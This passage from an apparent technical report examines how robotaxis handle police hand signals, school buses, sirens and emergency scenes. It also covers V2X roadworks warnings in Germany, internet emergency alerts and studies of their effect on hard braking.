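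If this is the same crash, the May report leaves out the most important fact, that an officer had told the robotaxi to stop. Without that fact, the crash looks like an ordinary misjudgement at a junction.

The robotaxi also moved off while a large object hid part of the junction. A cautious planner would allow for a car coming out from behind the object, whether or not an officer was present. Obeying the officer's order would have protected the robotaxi from a danger its sensors could not detect.

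Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash. According to Reuters, Waymo completed the update on 6 November, the day another of its robotaxis tried to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280. Waymo had fixed the priority fault behind its first school bus recall within weeks of identifying it. The hand-signal fault may have been harder to correct, but the company does not appear to have explained the difference in timing. It also does not appear to have published what the update changed, beyond saying that the vehicles now respond better to manual commands.

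### How software keeps or loses an order

A traffic light stays red for as long as drivers must stop. An officer may hold up a palm to a driver for two seconds, then turn away to wave on the cross traffic, and the driver still has to wait. If a bus then passes between them, the driver assumes the officer is still standing behind it.

The simplest software would base each decision only on what it detects at that moment. Once the bus hid the officer, the software would no longer take the order into account, and the vehicle would follow its usual rules for a junction. This fits what happened on 8 May, but Waymo's actual design may be more complicated.

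An object tracker can remember a police officer who is briefly hidden, but if the software attaches the officer's order to that record, it loses the order when the tracker deletes the record. Suppose the tracker keeps an undetected person for one second. A bus 12 metres long, moving at 5 metres per second, blocks the line of sight for about 2.4 seconds, so the tracker deletes the record before the bus has passed. When the officer reappears, the tracker registers a new person with no history, who may be facing the other way.

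The software can do better if it takes account of why it no longer detects the officer. Each frame without a detection changes the odds that the officer is still there:

new odds = old odds × P(no detection if present) / P(no detection if absent)

Suppose the odds that an officer is still there start at 19 to 1, and the detector misses an officer in plain view in 5% of frames. If the officer has left, an empty frame is almost certain. One empty frame therefore reduces the odds to about even, and a second reduces them to 1 to 21 (treating the frames as independent). That is reasonable when the view is open. If the officer would be hidden behind a bus, however, the frame will be empty whether or not the officer is there, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 however many frames go by. The software therefore has to work out which parts of the scene are out of view, and lidar helps because it measures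 where the bus is.

The officer could also wave the lane on while out of sight. If officers hold a lane for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment, the probability that an order still stands after t seconds is

e^(−t/30)

This gives a 92% chance that the order still holds after the bus's 2.4 seconds, so the vehicle should stay where it is. After a minute the chance is 14%. The order has probably lapsed by then, but a 14% chance of driving into traffic that an officer has waved through is far too high, so the vehicle needs new evidence before it moves.

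The software would be safer if it stored the order separately from its record of the officer and held it until something cancelled it, such as a wave from an officer or an answer from remote assistance. At a school bus, the wait can end when the lamps go out, but a hand signal has no equivalent, because an officer who has finished may just walk back to the patrol car. If a truck blocks the view of the officer leaving, a robotaxi that holds every order indefinitely will sit at a green light with traffic behind it. The software could also release the order when it has a clear view of the whole junction, detects no officer and finds that the traffic lights are working.

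### Detecting sirens and gestures

The German inspection company TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's procedures for first responders in 2024. It found that the vehicles can detect emergency vehicles and respond to the hand signals of traffic police, according to techyes' *Waymo robotaxi first responder tuv sud analysis* (2024), and concluded that the programme "meets industry standards". The hand-signal crash about a year and a half later does not contradict that finding, since a vehicle can have this ability and still fail when a bus drives past. An error rate would be more informative, but Waymo does not appear to have published one for sirens or gestures.

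Microphones can locate a siren from the small difference in the time at which its sound reaches each of them. For two microphones mounted side by side,

sin θ = cτ / d

where θ is the angle away from straight ahead, c is the speed of sound (343 metres per second), τ is the delay and d is the distance between the microphones. If they are a metre apart and the delay is 1.5 milliseconds, the siren is about 31 degrees to one side. Two microphones alone cannot distinguish a siren in front from one behind, so a vehicle needs more of them, and echoes from buildings can still give a false direction. Sirens are also more useful for detecting a fire engine on its way than one that has arrived, because crews generally switch the siren off once they have parked.

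Recognising gestures requires the camera. A common method uses one neural network to locate the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each frame and another to classify how they move over a second or two. Distance makes this difficult. In a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 120-degree view, an arm 60 centimetres long covers about 38 pixels at 30 metres, but a hand 10 centimetres wide covers only 6. The software can follow the arm but may not be able to tell whether the palm faces the vehicle, which often distinguishes "stop" from "come on".

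Classifying a gesture correctly doesn't establish who made it or whom it was meant for. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if a police detour leads onto a highway where the vehicle isn't allowed. A partial answer would be for the robotaxi to accept "stop" from almost anyone but require stronger evidence, such as a uniform and a patrol car nearby, before it accepts "go". Stopping for someone without authority usually wastes a little time, while going through a red light on a stranger's wave could kill someone. Pranksters could use this to delay robotaxis, but they can already do that by standing in front of one.

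### Robotaxis that block the way

NHTSA's letter groups vehicles that misread an emergency scene with vehicles that obstruct one. Engineers have to distinguish the two problems because a robotaxi can recognise an ambulance correctly and still obstruct it.

This may have happened in Austin on 1 March 2026, after a shooting outside a bar at about 2 a.m. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo stopped across the road in the path of responders. CBS News reports that the vehicle inched forward but did not clear the way for an ambulance. An officer appeared to speak with the company through the vehicle's external speaker, then got in and drove it away.

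Waymo told CBS News that the robotaxi had immediately begun a U-turn to get out of the way. If so, its software had detected the emergency, and the turn put the vehicle across the road. It is unclear why the robotaxi didn't complete the turn. Robert Luckritz, head of the county's emergency medical service, said that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the obstruction had affected any patient.

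In a similar incident in the same city on 14 September, two months after NHTSA's letter, an empty Waymo got in the way of a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights and siren on. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) reports that a human supervisor had to intervene, but gives no cause. The robotaxi may have failed to detect the engine, or detected it but found no path that its software allowed.

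The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused blocking on a much larger scale. *Waymo's lessons from the San Francisco power outage* (Awan, 2026) explains that nearly a third of the city lost electricity and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, that its vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area at the peak of the outage. The regulator counts only stops in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

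Over 96% of those stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to collect the vehicle. That recovery rate is good, but two minutes is a long stop if the vehicle is blocking an ambulance. The stops probably also strained remote assistance. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty, the number it reported two months later, there were about 23 stops per agent.

Better recognition of emergency vehicles would do little for a robotaxi that is waiting for an answer or stuck halfway through a turn. It needs faster help, or software that makes sure it has a way out before it stops. Measures against misread signals can also make robotaxis block the road more, since a robotaxi that follows an officer's order for longer will sometimes wait when it should move.

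### Training responders

Responders have had to learn to move driverless vehicles themselves. Morrison objected to this in an interview in Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026), saying that responders arriving at a scene are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". Hoodline's *atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in waymo robotaxis* (2026) reports that Atlanta's police nevertheless have a six-page procedure for officers who have to manage a Waymo at a chaotic scene.

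Texas commissioned a broader study, *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), which catalogued the situations in which responders meet these vehicles and the plans that operators write for them. It led to a guide for responders and another for recognising automated vehicles. Such training goes out of date quickly. Some operators started or stopped running in Texas during the 20-month project, and the team advises readers to check any information before relying on it.

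The officer in Austin could drive the Waymo away because it had a steering wheel. Zoox's own robotaxi has no manual controls, and on 30 July NHTSA allowed the company to put it into commercial service. The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Mondaq. Nobody at the scene can drive one of these away, so responders will depend on Zoox's remote staff.

Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill in Congress, would make that staff easier to reach. It would require operators to send guides to every response agency in their area and to run a 24-hour hotline that responds within 30 seconds. It would also order NHTSA to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support responders. The hotline would help most with a robotaxi that has already stopped, because one moving at 25 mph covers about 335 metres in 30 seconds and could reach the fire hoses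 before anyone answered the call.

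## Radio warnings from roadworks and emergency vehicles to cars

A radio transmitter on a fire engine could warn an approaching robotaxi in about a tenth of a second, without a phone call. Engineers call such links V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything". Links between a vehicle and roadside equipment or the road operator's systems are called V2I, short for "vehicle-to-infrastructure".

Road crews and emergency vehicles can use radio to send cars information that drivers otherwise have to infer from lamps, cones and parked vehicles. The signal gets through smoke and darkness, and a camera-only car can receive it as well as a robotaxi with lidar can. Radio warnings could therefore prevent many cases in which a car fails to detect something or misreads a scene. They would help little when the car's planning software already has the right information but gives priority to something else, as Waymo's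 did beside school buses.

### From the trailer to the planner

For short jobs on a German motorway, the road crew closes a lane with a trailer that carries a large board and an arrow. According to DVR (2023), the German Road Safety Council, the trailer stands at least 50 metres before the work site and orders traffic into the next lane. These trailers now transmit a warning as well. In outline, it travels from the trailer to an automated vehicle like this:

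1. A unit on the trailer fixes its position by satellite.
2. It composes a message with the type of event, the location, the lanes closed and the period for which the warning is valid.
3. It signs the message with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for the sender.
4. It broadcasts the message to every receiver in range and keeps repeating it.
5. The car checks the signature, the certificate and the time, and discards the message if any of them is wrong.
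6. The car compares the location with its own position, direction and lane, and ignores a closure on the opposite carriageway.
7. If the closure lies ahead, the car passes it to the planner.

In most cars on the road today, the radio message only triggers a warning to the driver. *Driving into the Future*, by Kapsch TrafficCom, which supplies the transmitters for about two thirds of the German network, describes a dashboard alert that changes as the car gets closer to the hazard.

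The European message format for these warnings is the Decentralised Environmental Notification Message (DENM), defined by the standards body ETSI. According to *With C-ITS we can get ourselves connected* (Lenczowski, 2025), a DENM contains a header, a description of the event with a numerical cause code, a location, and optional details such as speed limits and the presence of workers. The sender can update or cancel a DENM when the situation changes. The American equivalents are in SAE J2735, a message set from SAE International.

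| Purpose | Europe (ETSI) | United States (SAE J2735) |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or a closed lane | DENM, cause code 3 | Traveler Information Message or Roadside Alert |
| Emergency vehicle on its way | DENM, cause code 95 | Emergency Vehicle Alert |
| Rescue work in progress | DENM, cause code 15 | Roadside Alert or Emergency Vehicle Alert |
| A vehicle's own position and speed, several times a second | Cooperative Awareness Message | Basic Safety Message |

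The separate European codes for an emergency vehicle on its way and for rescue work in progress are useful because the warning lamps look much the same in both cases. A radio message can still be too vague, however. If the patrol cars on Interstate 280 had transmitted only "police vehicle, lights on", the Waymo robotaxi would still have needed a rule against passing them.

### Two incompatible radios

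Two radio technologies can carry these messages, both at around 5.9 gigahertz. Germany's trailers use ITS-G5, a form of Wi-Fi for moving vehicles. It is based on the IEEE 802.11p standard, as is an older American system, Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC). These radios wait until the channel is quiet before transmitting.

The alternative is C-V2X, which comes from the mobile phone industry. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the trade association 5GAA defines it as covering both direct links and links through a mobile network. In direct mode, the radios reserve their own recurring time slots and need no phone mast. Warnings sent through the network have other weaknesses.

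The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) noted in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2021) that C-V2X and DSRC are incompatible. A car with one kind of radio cannot receive a warning sent by the other, even if the message is identical. A direct C-V2X radio, the kind the United States has chosen, would receive nothing from a German trailer. This could matter to Waymo, which planned to start mapping and testing in Germany in autumn 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

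### How much road a message gains

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), for example, needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. If it first recognises the cones at 150 metres, any delay means harder braking. If it receives a radio warning at 600 metres, it has 450 metres before it must start braking, or 15 seconds at full speed, which is enough to change lanes without forcing anyone else to brake.

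The real range varies widely. Kapsch TrafficCom gives about 500 metres for the German trailers, which would leave 350 metres. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* gives up to 800 metres for the radios in its cars. Both companies are describing their own products. In a field test in *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026), a Volkswagen ID.4 about 220 metres from a roadside transmitter could not receive its DENMs. A robot closer to the transmitter received and rebroadcast them, and the car, 83 metres from the robot, could then decode them. Buildings, bends and trucks can block the signal, so 600 metres is plausible on an open motorway but unreliable in a city.

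Repetition makes up for some of the losses. In the field test, messages from the roadside transmitter arrived at the robot about every half second. Suppose that at long range only one message in five gets through to a car. In five seconds, during which the car covers 150 metres, the trailer sends ten, and the probability that at least one arrives is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

This assumes that the losses are independent. In traffic they often aren't, because a truck that blocks one message will probably block the next one too.

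The transmission delay hardly matters by comparison. *Aveiro Tech City Living Lab* (2022) measured it for emergency vehicle warnings in the Portuguese city of Aveiro. In the slowest arrangement, a roadside unit further along the road sent the DENM, and the median delay was 89 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 2.7 metres in that time. Messages sent by the emergency vehicle itself arrived sooner but had a shorter range.

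### The wrong lane

Motorway lanes are roughly 3.6 metres wide, so a trailer in the middle of one is 1.8 metres from the lane marking. If its reported position is wrong by 3 metres sideways, the message places it in the neighbouring lane, which can be worse than sending no message. For example, if the right-hand lane is closed but the message places the closure in the middle lane, a car in the middle lane that obeys the message will move right, towards the workers.

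The car's own position is uncertain too. Suppose that the trailer and the car each have a typical sideways error (a standard deviation) of 1.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined figure is

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 metres

and the closure will appear more than 1.8 metres from its true place about 40% of the time. Two receivers close together share some of their satellite errors, which cancel out, so the real figure could be lower. Correction services can also bring the error well below a metre, at extra cost.

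A better solution is to send the lane itself, as in "rightmost lane closed". The car then needs to know only which lane it is in, which it can usually tell from the lane markings. But if a worker enters the closed lane into the trailer's unit by hand, they can enter the wrong one, and Lenczowski points out that the layout of a work zone may change daily.

An automated vehicle could also use the message for tasks that don't need such precision. A warning that an unspecified lane is closed in 600 metres is enough reason to slow down and lower the threshold for detecting cones. The cameras and lidar can then identify the closed lane from closer up.

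### Germany's warning trailers

Autobahn GmbH, the state company that runs Germany's 13,000 kilometres of motorway, chose day roadworks for its first service of this kind because serious rear-end crashes are particularly likely there. It announced in *Künftig noch mehr Sicherheit an Tagesbaustellen* (2022) that all of its roughly 1,500 trailers would have the system by the end of 2023. The rollout took about two years longer than planned and covered fewer trailers. Rogerson reported in *German motorists warned of approaching roadworks* (December 2025) that all 1,200 trailers in the country now send warnings.

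Germany has around 300,000 day roadworks a year, or about 250 for each trailer. One transmitter therefore covers a different site almost every working day, which makes trailers a much cheaper place to put a radio than the roadside. Hill (2023), in *Kapsch TrafficCom signs €7m C-ITS deal with German Autobahn*, puts the initial contract at €7 million for about 1,200 units, or just under €6,000 each, and says it could grow to €36 million. (Those units are for two of the network's three regions, so they don't match the count of trailers exactly. Some may be spares.)

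#### Who receives the warnings

More than 2.3 million vehicles in Europe can receive the signals, according to Rogerson. CARIAD's *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company, gives the same figure for Volkswagen vehicles built with this radio, so nearly all the receivers seem to come from one group of brands. The radio is standard in the ID.7 and optional in the Golf, T-Roc, Tiguan, Tayron, Passat, ID.3, ID.4 and ID.5. Three Cupra models and two Volkswagen vans also offer it.

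The European Union has roughly 250 million cars, so fewer than one in a hundred can receive a trailer's warning. The share is probably higher in Germany, where Volkswagen sells more cars. Drivers also have to switch the function on, and the published figures don't show how many do. The system was standard on the Golf 8 when Euro NCAP (2020), the European crash-testing programme, gave it an award, but Volkswagen now lists it as an option.

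When few cars have radios, warnings between cars suffer much more than warnings from roadworks trailers. If 1% of cars have a radio, the chance that two cars meeting at random both have one is 1 in 10,000. But if every trailer has one, an equipped car gets a warning at every site, even if no other car has a radio. This is a good argument for starting with roadworks, and it is stronger for robotaxis because a company can fit receivers to its whole fleet at once.

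The more serious gap is that the warnings currently go mostly to passenger cars rather than trucks. DVR estimates that collisions with these trailers make up 5% to 6% of all serious rear-end truck crashes on German motorways, and some kill road workers or people in the truck. Volkswagen names trucks among the road users that "could also be networked" in the future.

In Volkswagen cars with Travel Assist, an optional driver assistance feature, a radio message about the end of a queue can already make the car slow down before the queue is visible. Volkswagen calls the radio a "virtual sensor". Volkswagen does not say whether a trailer's warning can also make the car slow down.

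### What the warnings change

Autobahn GmbH does not appear to have published any measurements of how the trailers affect speeds or crashes. Lenczowski, who works in sales for the traffic equipment maker Swarco, writes that warnings at several European test sites cut hard braking by 61% and near misses by 37%, but he doesn't name the study. CARIAD states that partial braking triggered by radio could prevent 80% of the crashes in a simulation. That figure comes from *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025), which studied collisions with approaching vehicles, including ones hidden behind an obstruction, so it is not evidence about roadworks.

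The best measurement comes from Queensland, Australia, where 355 drivers had a warning display fitted to their own cars for nine months. Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Ipswich Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Evaluation* (2022) compared their driving with the display on and off, and with a control group that never got warnings. The display gave a roadworks warning only to drivers going too fast for the site. The warning reduced average speed by 1.1% on the approach and by 3.1% inside the works, or about 1 and 3 km/h for someone driving at 100 km/h. Warnings about queues ahead made no significant difference to speed.

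These reductions are real but small. The roadworks warnings also reached the cars over the mobile network, so the study measures how drivers respond to a warning, not how well direct radio delivers it. The department estimated that its various warnings could prevent 3% to 11% of the relevant types of serious crash if every vehicle in the region had them. It calculated this from the changes in speed, not a count of crashes.

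In Northern Europe, Traficom's *NordicWay 3 Evaluation Report* (2024) found that warned drivers changed their speed correctly near an accident, without hazardous side effects. *Roadworks warning-closure of a lane, the Impact of C-ITS messages*, a simulation study for the Italian part of a European programme, found that lane-closure messages cut delays before the roadworks by up to 8.66%, but could disrupt traffic when few cars had the system. Cars in the closing lane reached the roadworks about 10 km/h faster. The higher speed helps traffic flow, but it is less clear whether it helps the people working there.

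None of this provides much evidence about automated vehicles. A human driver who gets a warning has usually seen the signs or soon will, so the message adds little, but a robotaxi that has failed to recognise a line of cones could gain far more from it. Nobody seems to have measured this benefit on public roads.

### A school bus with a transmitter in Georgia

The American pilots are much smaller. In 2021, Audi and several partners fitted one school bus in the Atlanta suburb of Alpharetta with a C-V2X radio. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that an Audi SUV with a matching radio gave its driver a visual and audible alert when the bus was picking up or dropping off children. Separate beacons warned of school zones. NEMA (2022), the electrical manufacturers' association, adds that the roadside units sat in the existing school zone equipment.

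The alert can arrive before the driver sees the bus, which helps most on hilly or winding roads, according to Traffic Technology Today's *Audi, Applied Information and partners demonstrate C-V2X for improved school zone safety*. The article cites an estimate that drivers illegally passed school buses 17 million times in the United States in 2019. The pilot used one bus and one car, so it could show that the equipment worked but not whether it would reduce illegal passing.

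In a related Georgia project, two school buses used their radios to request green lights at 62 traffic signals, and their trips took 13% less time, according to a company release on Business Wire. Faster trips give a school district a reason to pay for the radios even while hardly any cars can receive the stop-arm warning.

Such a radio could have helped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, where Waymo's software prompted a remote agent to check whether a school bus had its signals on, and the agent answered incorrectly. A transmitter wired to the bus's lamp switch would have sent the correct status, and SAE J2735 already has a value for school bus lights. The radio probably wouldn't have helped with the fault behind Waymo's first school bus recall, because those robotaxis had already responded to the bus.

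Cost is a bigger obstacle for school buses than for trailers. The United States has nearly half a million school buses, and equipping them all at the German price of about €6,000 a unit, which is only a rough guide, would cost nearly €3 billion. School districts would pay most of this, while much of the early benefit would go to the few companies whose vehicles can receive the messages. A city could reasonably ask robotaxi companies to contribute.

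### Old, false and forged messages

Direct radio has an advantage over a database when roadworks end, because the broadcast stops when the crew switches off the trailer, or moves with the trailer if they tow it away. But cars may still hold an earlier message. If a message is valid for ten minutes and the crew leaves after two, a car could avoid an open lane for the other eight unless it receives a cancellation. A shorter validity period reduces this problem, but a car that loses the signal behind a truck may then discard a warning about a lane that is still closed. Repeating the message often allows a fairly short validity period with little risk of this.

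A crew can also forget to switch off the transmitter before driving home, so it keeps sending authentic but false warnings of a closed lane. The car can detect some of these, for instance by checking whether the reported closure is moving along the motorway at 80 km/h.

Someone without a valid key can't sign a message that passes the check, and any change to a genuine message invalidates its signature. Replaying a recorded warning elsewhere also fails, because the trailer signs the time and location as part of the message. European certificates also specify which kinds of event a sender may report, so a key taken from an ordinary car shouldn't work for announcing roadworks.

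A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that the content is true. An attacker who feeds the trailer false satellite signals, or breaks into the system that manages it, can get a false closure message signed with a genuine key. Kapsch TrafficCom controls its units through cloud software, so the security of such systems matters as much as the cryptography. *Znaki na autostradzie mogą kłamać. Nowy raport obnażył poważny problem*, an article on the Polish news site Interia, describes a confidential German audit that found serious gaps in Autobahn GmbH's IT security, with no single unit responsible for it. The article covers overhead signs and tunnel controls but doesn't mention the trailers.

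Kapsch TrafficCom's *C-ITS Project in Germany* leaves carmakers to ensure that the warnings they display are accurate. For an automated vehicle, a sensible precaution is to limit what a message can make the car do. A forged warning can cause a crash if it can trigger hard braking at 70 mph, but if it can only make the car slow down or leave a lane gently, it causes delay and perhaps a traffic jam. A jammer that blocks the radio altogether should leave the car no worse off than one without a receiver.

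#### Privacy

A car can receive a trailer's warning without revealing anything about its driver, because it doesn't have to transmit anything. But the same radio usually also broadcasts the car's position and speed several times a second, so anyone with receivers along a road could in principle track the car. Volkswagen says its messages are anonymous and the function stays off until the user activates it.

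Such systems typically change the car's temporary identity at intervals. This works well in dense traffic but poorly on an empty road, where the old and new identities obviously belong to the same car. Autobahn GmbH also plans to collect data from passing cars to detect fog, heavy rain and congestion. Rogerson describes these data as pseudonymised, which is weaker than anonymous because someone may still be able to link the records to a person.

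### American rules in 2026

The FCC's 2021 rules gave the lower 45 megahertz of the 5.9 gigahertz band to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and kept the upper 30, from 5.895 to 5.925 gigahertz, for transport. They also required transport radios to move from DSRC to C-V2X. The final technical rules, published in the Federal Register as *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (FCC, 2024), took effect on 11 February 2025. Existing DSRC licences must end by 14 December 2026 (FCC, 2024).

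Road agencies that bought DSRC equipment early therefore have to replace it or switch it off. The FCC refused to set up a fund for this. Fitzgerald and Harper report in *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment* that the FCC reasoned that the long proceeding and two-year transition gave agencies time to fit the cost into their normal budgets. That may be so, but an agency that has already replaced one set of radios has good reason to hesitate before buying many more.

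The new rules removed one obstacle, the need for a temporary waiver to use C-V2X, according to ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024). The trade association called the rules a major step towards the federal government's National V2X Deployment Plan. The Department of Transportation published that plan in August 2024, with voluntary targets of having the technology on 20% of the National Highway System by 2028 and on all of it by 2036. It is unclear how much progress the country had made by late 2026. Researchers, including Arockiasamy and Vinel in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026), still describe large-scale deployment worldwide as limited.

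No American robotaxi company appears to have said publicly that its vehicles act on direct radio warnings. Geo News' *Next-gen Waymo robotaxi set for commercial ride-hailing, but first for Waymo employees* describes cameras, lidar and radar in Waymo's sixth-generation system and mentions no V2X radio, though a short news article could easily omit one. Even if the vehicles have a V2X receiver, it would pick up few warnings because American roads have so few transmitters.

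### Should an automated vehicle depend on the radio?

Developers of automated vehicles generally hold, with good reason, that a vehicle must be safe without any help from the road. A fire crew that has just arrived may not have a transmitter, a transmitter's battery can run out, and an officer who stops traffic with a raised hand sends no radio message. A robotaxi that needed a radio warning to stay out of a closed lane would be unsafe on almost every street in the United States.

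This is a good reason for vehicles not to rely on the messages, but they can still benefit from receiving them. Suppose a vehicle's own sensors and software fail to recognise one closure in 100, and 80% of closures have a working transmitter. If these failures are independent, a vehicle that also receives the messages would miss one closure in 500. The gain is smaller if the failures tend to happen together, as they would in the first minutes of an incident, before anyone has put out cones or a transmitter trailer. A transmitter on the fire engine that switches on with the warning lamps would help during those minutes, so it may be better to fit the next radios to emergency vehicles than to install them at more roadworks.

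The harder problem is what the vehicle infers from silence. Suppose that 5% of the places where its cameras are unsure turn out to be closed lanes. If only 1% of closures have transmitters, hearing nothing barely changes that figure. If 95% have them, silence lowers it to

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

A planner that used this figure would be right nearly every time, but it would drive less cautiously into the few closures that have no transmitter. A neural network trained on recordings that include radio messages could learn such a rule without anyone programming it, and its camera-based recognition of cones could get worse unnoticed.

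The simplest safeguard is to make the car drive more cautiously when it receives a warning, but never less cautiously because it hasn't received one. Developers could also withhold warnings at random during training and test every software release with the radio switched off.

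## Internet alerts and work zone data feeds

A warning can also reach a car over the mobile phone network, through one or more servers. It can reach cars that are around a bend or behind a truck, and most new cars need no special radio because they already have a mobile connection. But this route depends on phone coverage along the road and on computers run by several organisations.

Live alerts start when someone switches on equipment on a vehicle or at a work site. Work zone data feeds are online lists of closures, which a road agency can publish days in advance.

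### From the light switch to the dashboard

One widely used live service is Safety Cloud, run by the Chicago company HAAS Alert. Sakhare, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Impact of Vehicle Digital Communication Alerts on Vehicles*, describe how it sends warnings to the navigation app Waze. With a carmaker's server in place of Waze, an alert from a fire engine travels like this:

1. The crew switches on the engine's warning lights, and a transponder wired to them starts an alert.
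2. The transponder sends its position to HAAS Alert's server, every two seconds while the engine is moving.
3. HAAS Alert's server passes the alert to the carmaker's server.
4. Software selects the cars that are approaching the engine.
5. Those cars display a warning.
6. The alert ends when the crew switches the lights off.

The screen in a Škoda shows the distance and direction of an emergency vehicle and an animation of how to make way for it, according to *HAAS Alert V2X alerts now available for Škoda* (Arminas, 2026).

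Because the light switch triggers the alert, the crew has nothing extra to do, which is a big advantage at a fire. But the switch indicates only that an engine is at work, not which lane it blocks. And if a crew switched the lights off once the scene was secure, the alert would end while the engine was still in the lane.

Indiana tried a cheaper method for its highway patrol vans, called Hoosier Helpers. The vans' existing trackers reported every 30 seconds, and software created an alert when a van moved slower than 2 mph within a tenth of a mile of an interstate. A car at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres between two reports. The rule would also produce an alert for a van stuck in ordinary traffic.

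### Which cars show the alerts

| Carmaker | Feature | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Stellantis (Jeep, Dodge, Ram, Chrysler, Alfa Romeo) | Alerts on the central screen of some models | By 2022 |
| Mercedes-Benz in the US | Emergency Vehicle Alert, a beta feature | September 2024 |
| Volkswagen of America | Road Awareness Alerts | November 2024 |
| Škoda | Emergency Vehicle Approaching alert | 2025 |

The Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen dates come from the trade magazine ITS International. Volkswagen includes the alerts in most cars with the necessary equipment from model year 2024 on, according to HAAS Alert's *Safety Cloud® Included in Volkswagen Suite of Safety Features*. In June 2026, HAAS Alert launched an app that carmakers can install in cars running Android Automotive, Google's dashboard operating system (HAAS Alert, 2026).

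HAAS Alert claims that more than 5,000 organisations use Safety Cloud and that it has delivered over a billion alerts. Those organisations include towing companies and construction fleets, and each may have equipped only some of its vehicles. The United States has more than 27,000 fire departments and about 18,000 police agencies, so most of these departments and agencies evidently don't use it yet.

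Coverage grows one organisation at a time. Cleveland was fitting 36 fire department vehicles to send alerts in June 2026, according to FireRescue1's *Cleveland fire trucks to alert drivers through navigation apps* (2026). In March, Fleetworthy (2026), which supplies software to trucking companies, offered emergency vehicle alerts on interstates in about a third of US states. Some European countries are further ahead. In the Netherlands, for example, nearly all ambulances are connected.

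#### Do automated vehicles act on them?

No company appears to have said publicly that its automated driving system acts on these alerts. In the cars above, the alert is a message to the driver.

Kodiak AI, which develops driverless trucks, comes closest to using internet alerts in driving decisions. When its trucks stop on the shoulder, they use Safety Cloud to warn other drivers. The Trucker's *Kodiak AI adds Safety Cloud to its autonomous trucking solution* reports that Kodiak "may add" the ability to receive alerts and use them in driving decisions. CBS News' *Waymo launches pothole data-sharing program in Austin* says Waymo uses a Waze platform for cities to share data on the potholes its robotaxis find, but doesn't mention the robotaxis receiving hazard alerts.

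### The Purdue studies of hard braking

The most cited evidence for live alerts comes from Purdue University. Indiana's transport department paid for the research, and HAAS Alert supplied some of the data. The studies concern queue-warning trucks, which carry a message board and flashing lights and stay behind the end of a traffic queue to warn approaching drivers. Indiana's trucks also sent alerts to navigation apps.

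In their 2021 report, Sakhare and colleagues compared two queues on Interstate 65. Cars braked hard 29 times behind a crash with no warning truck, and three times the evening before at a work zone that had one. Braking counted as hard if the car decelerated by more than about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

*Impacts to Traffic Behavior from Queue Warning Truck* (Sakhare, Mahlberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison, covering May to July 2021. It used data from connected cars, which made up roughly 6% of traffic.

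| | No truck or alert | Truck and alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of queuing | 58 | 370 |
| Recorded trips into the queue | 4,195 | 6,240 |
| Hard-braking events | 620 | 163 |
| Events per 100 trips | 14.8 | 2.6 |

That is a fall of about 80%, but the two sets of queues were very different. The queues with trucks all formed in the evening within a few miles of one work zone, while those without trucks were spread over nearly 90 miles of road and mostly began in the afternoon. Traffic was also much heavier without the trucks, at 72 recorded trips per hour compared with 17. Queues grow faster in heavy traffic, so drivers come upon the end more suddenly, which probably explains some of the difference in braking.

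The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the truck, which is large, lit up and easy to see. Sakhare and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021 and planned a better test, with alerts from 15 Hoosier Helpers and none from about 20 others. They promised results in 2022, but their report that year left out the Hoosier Helpers. HAAS Alert (2021) nevertheless calls the work a "Purdue University Study on HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud".

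A nine-day record from Interstate 69 shows that much besides the trucks' lights affects braking. The two trucks had their lights on for just under seven hours each on a Sunday and for about as long the day before, but hard-braking events rose from 13 on Saturday, the fewest of the nine days, to 196 on Sunday. The similar hours weaken the 2021 report's suggestion that a lack of active trucks may explain Sunday's count.

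#### Alerts without a truck

Desai, Sakhare and colleagues (2025), in *Communication of Fixed and Mobile Warnings to Commercial Trucks Using In-Cab Notification*, studied alerts that reached truck drivers without any warning vehicle on the road. The state paid for this study too, and the alert provider, Drivewyze, supplied the data. Drivewyze detects slow traffic from the speeds of connected vehicles.

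Thirty seconds after a congestion alert, 15% of 13,525 trucks had slowed by at least 5 mph. After a "dangerous slowdown" alert, 21% of 1,060 trucks had done so. The study had no comparison group of trucks without alerts, so some of these drivers may have slowed because they could already see brake lights. Other drivers may have become more attentive without slowing down, which speed data can't show.

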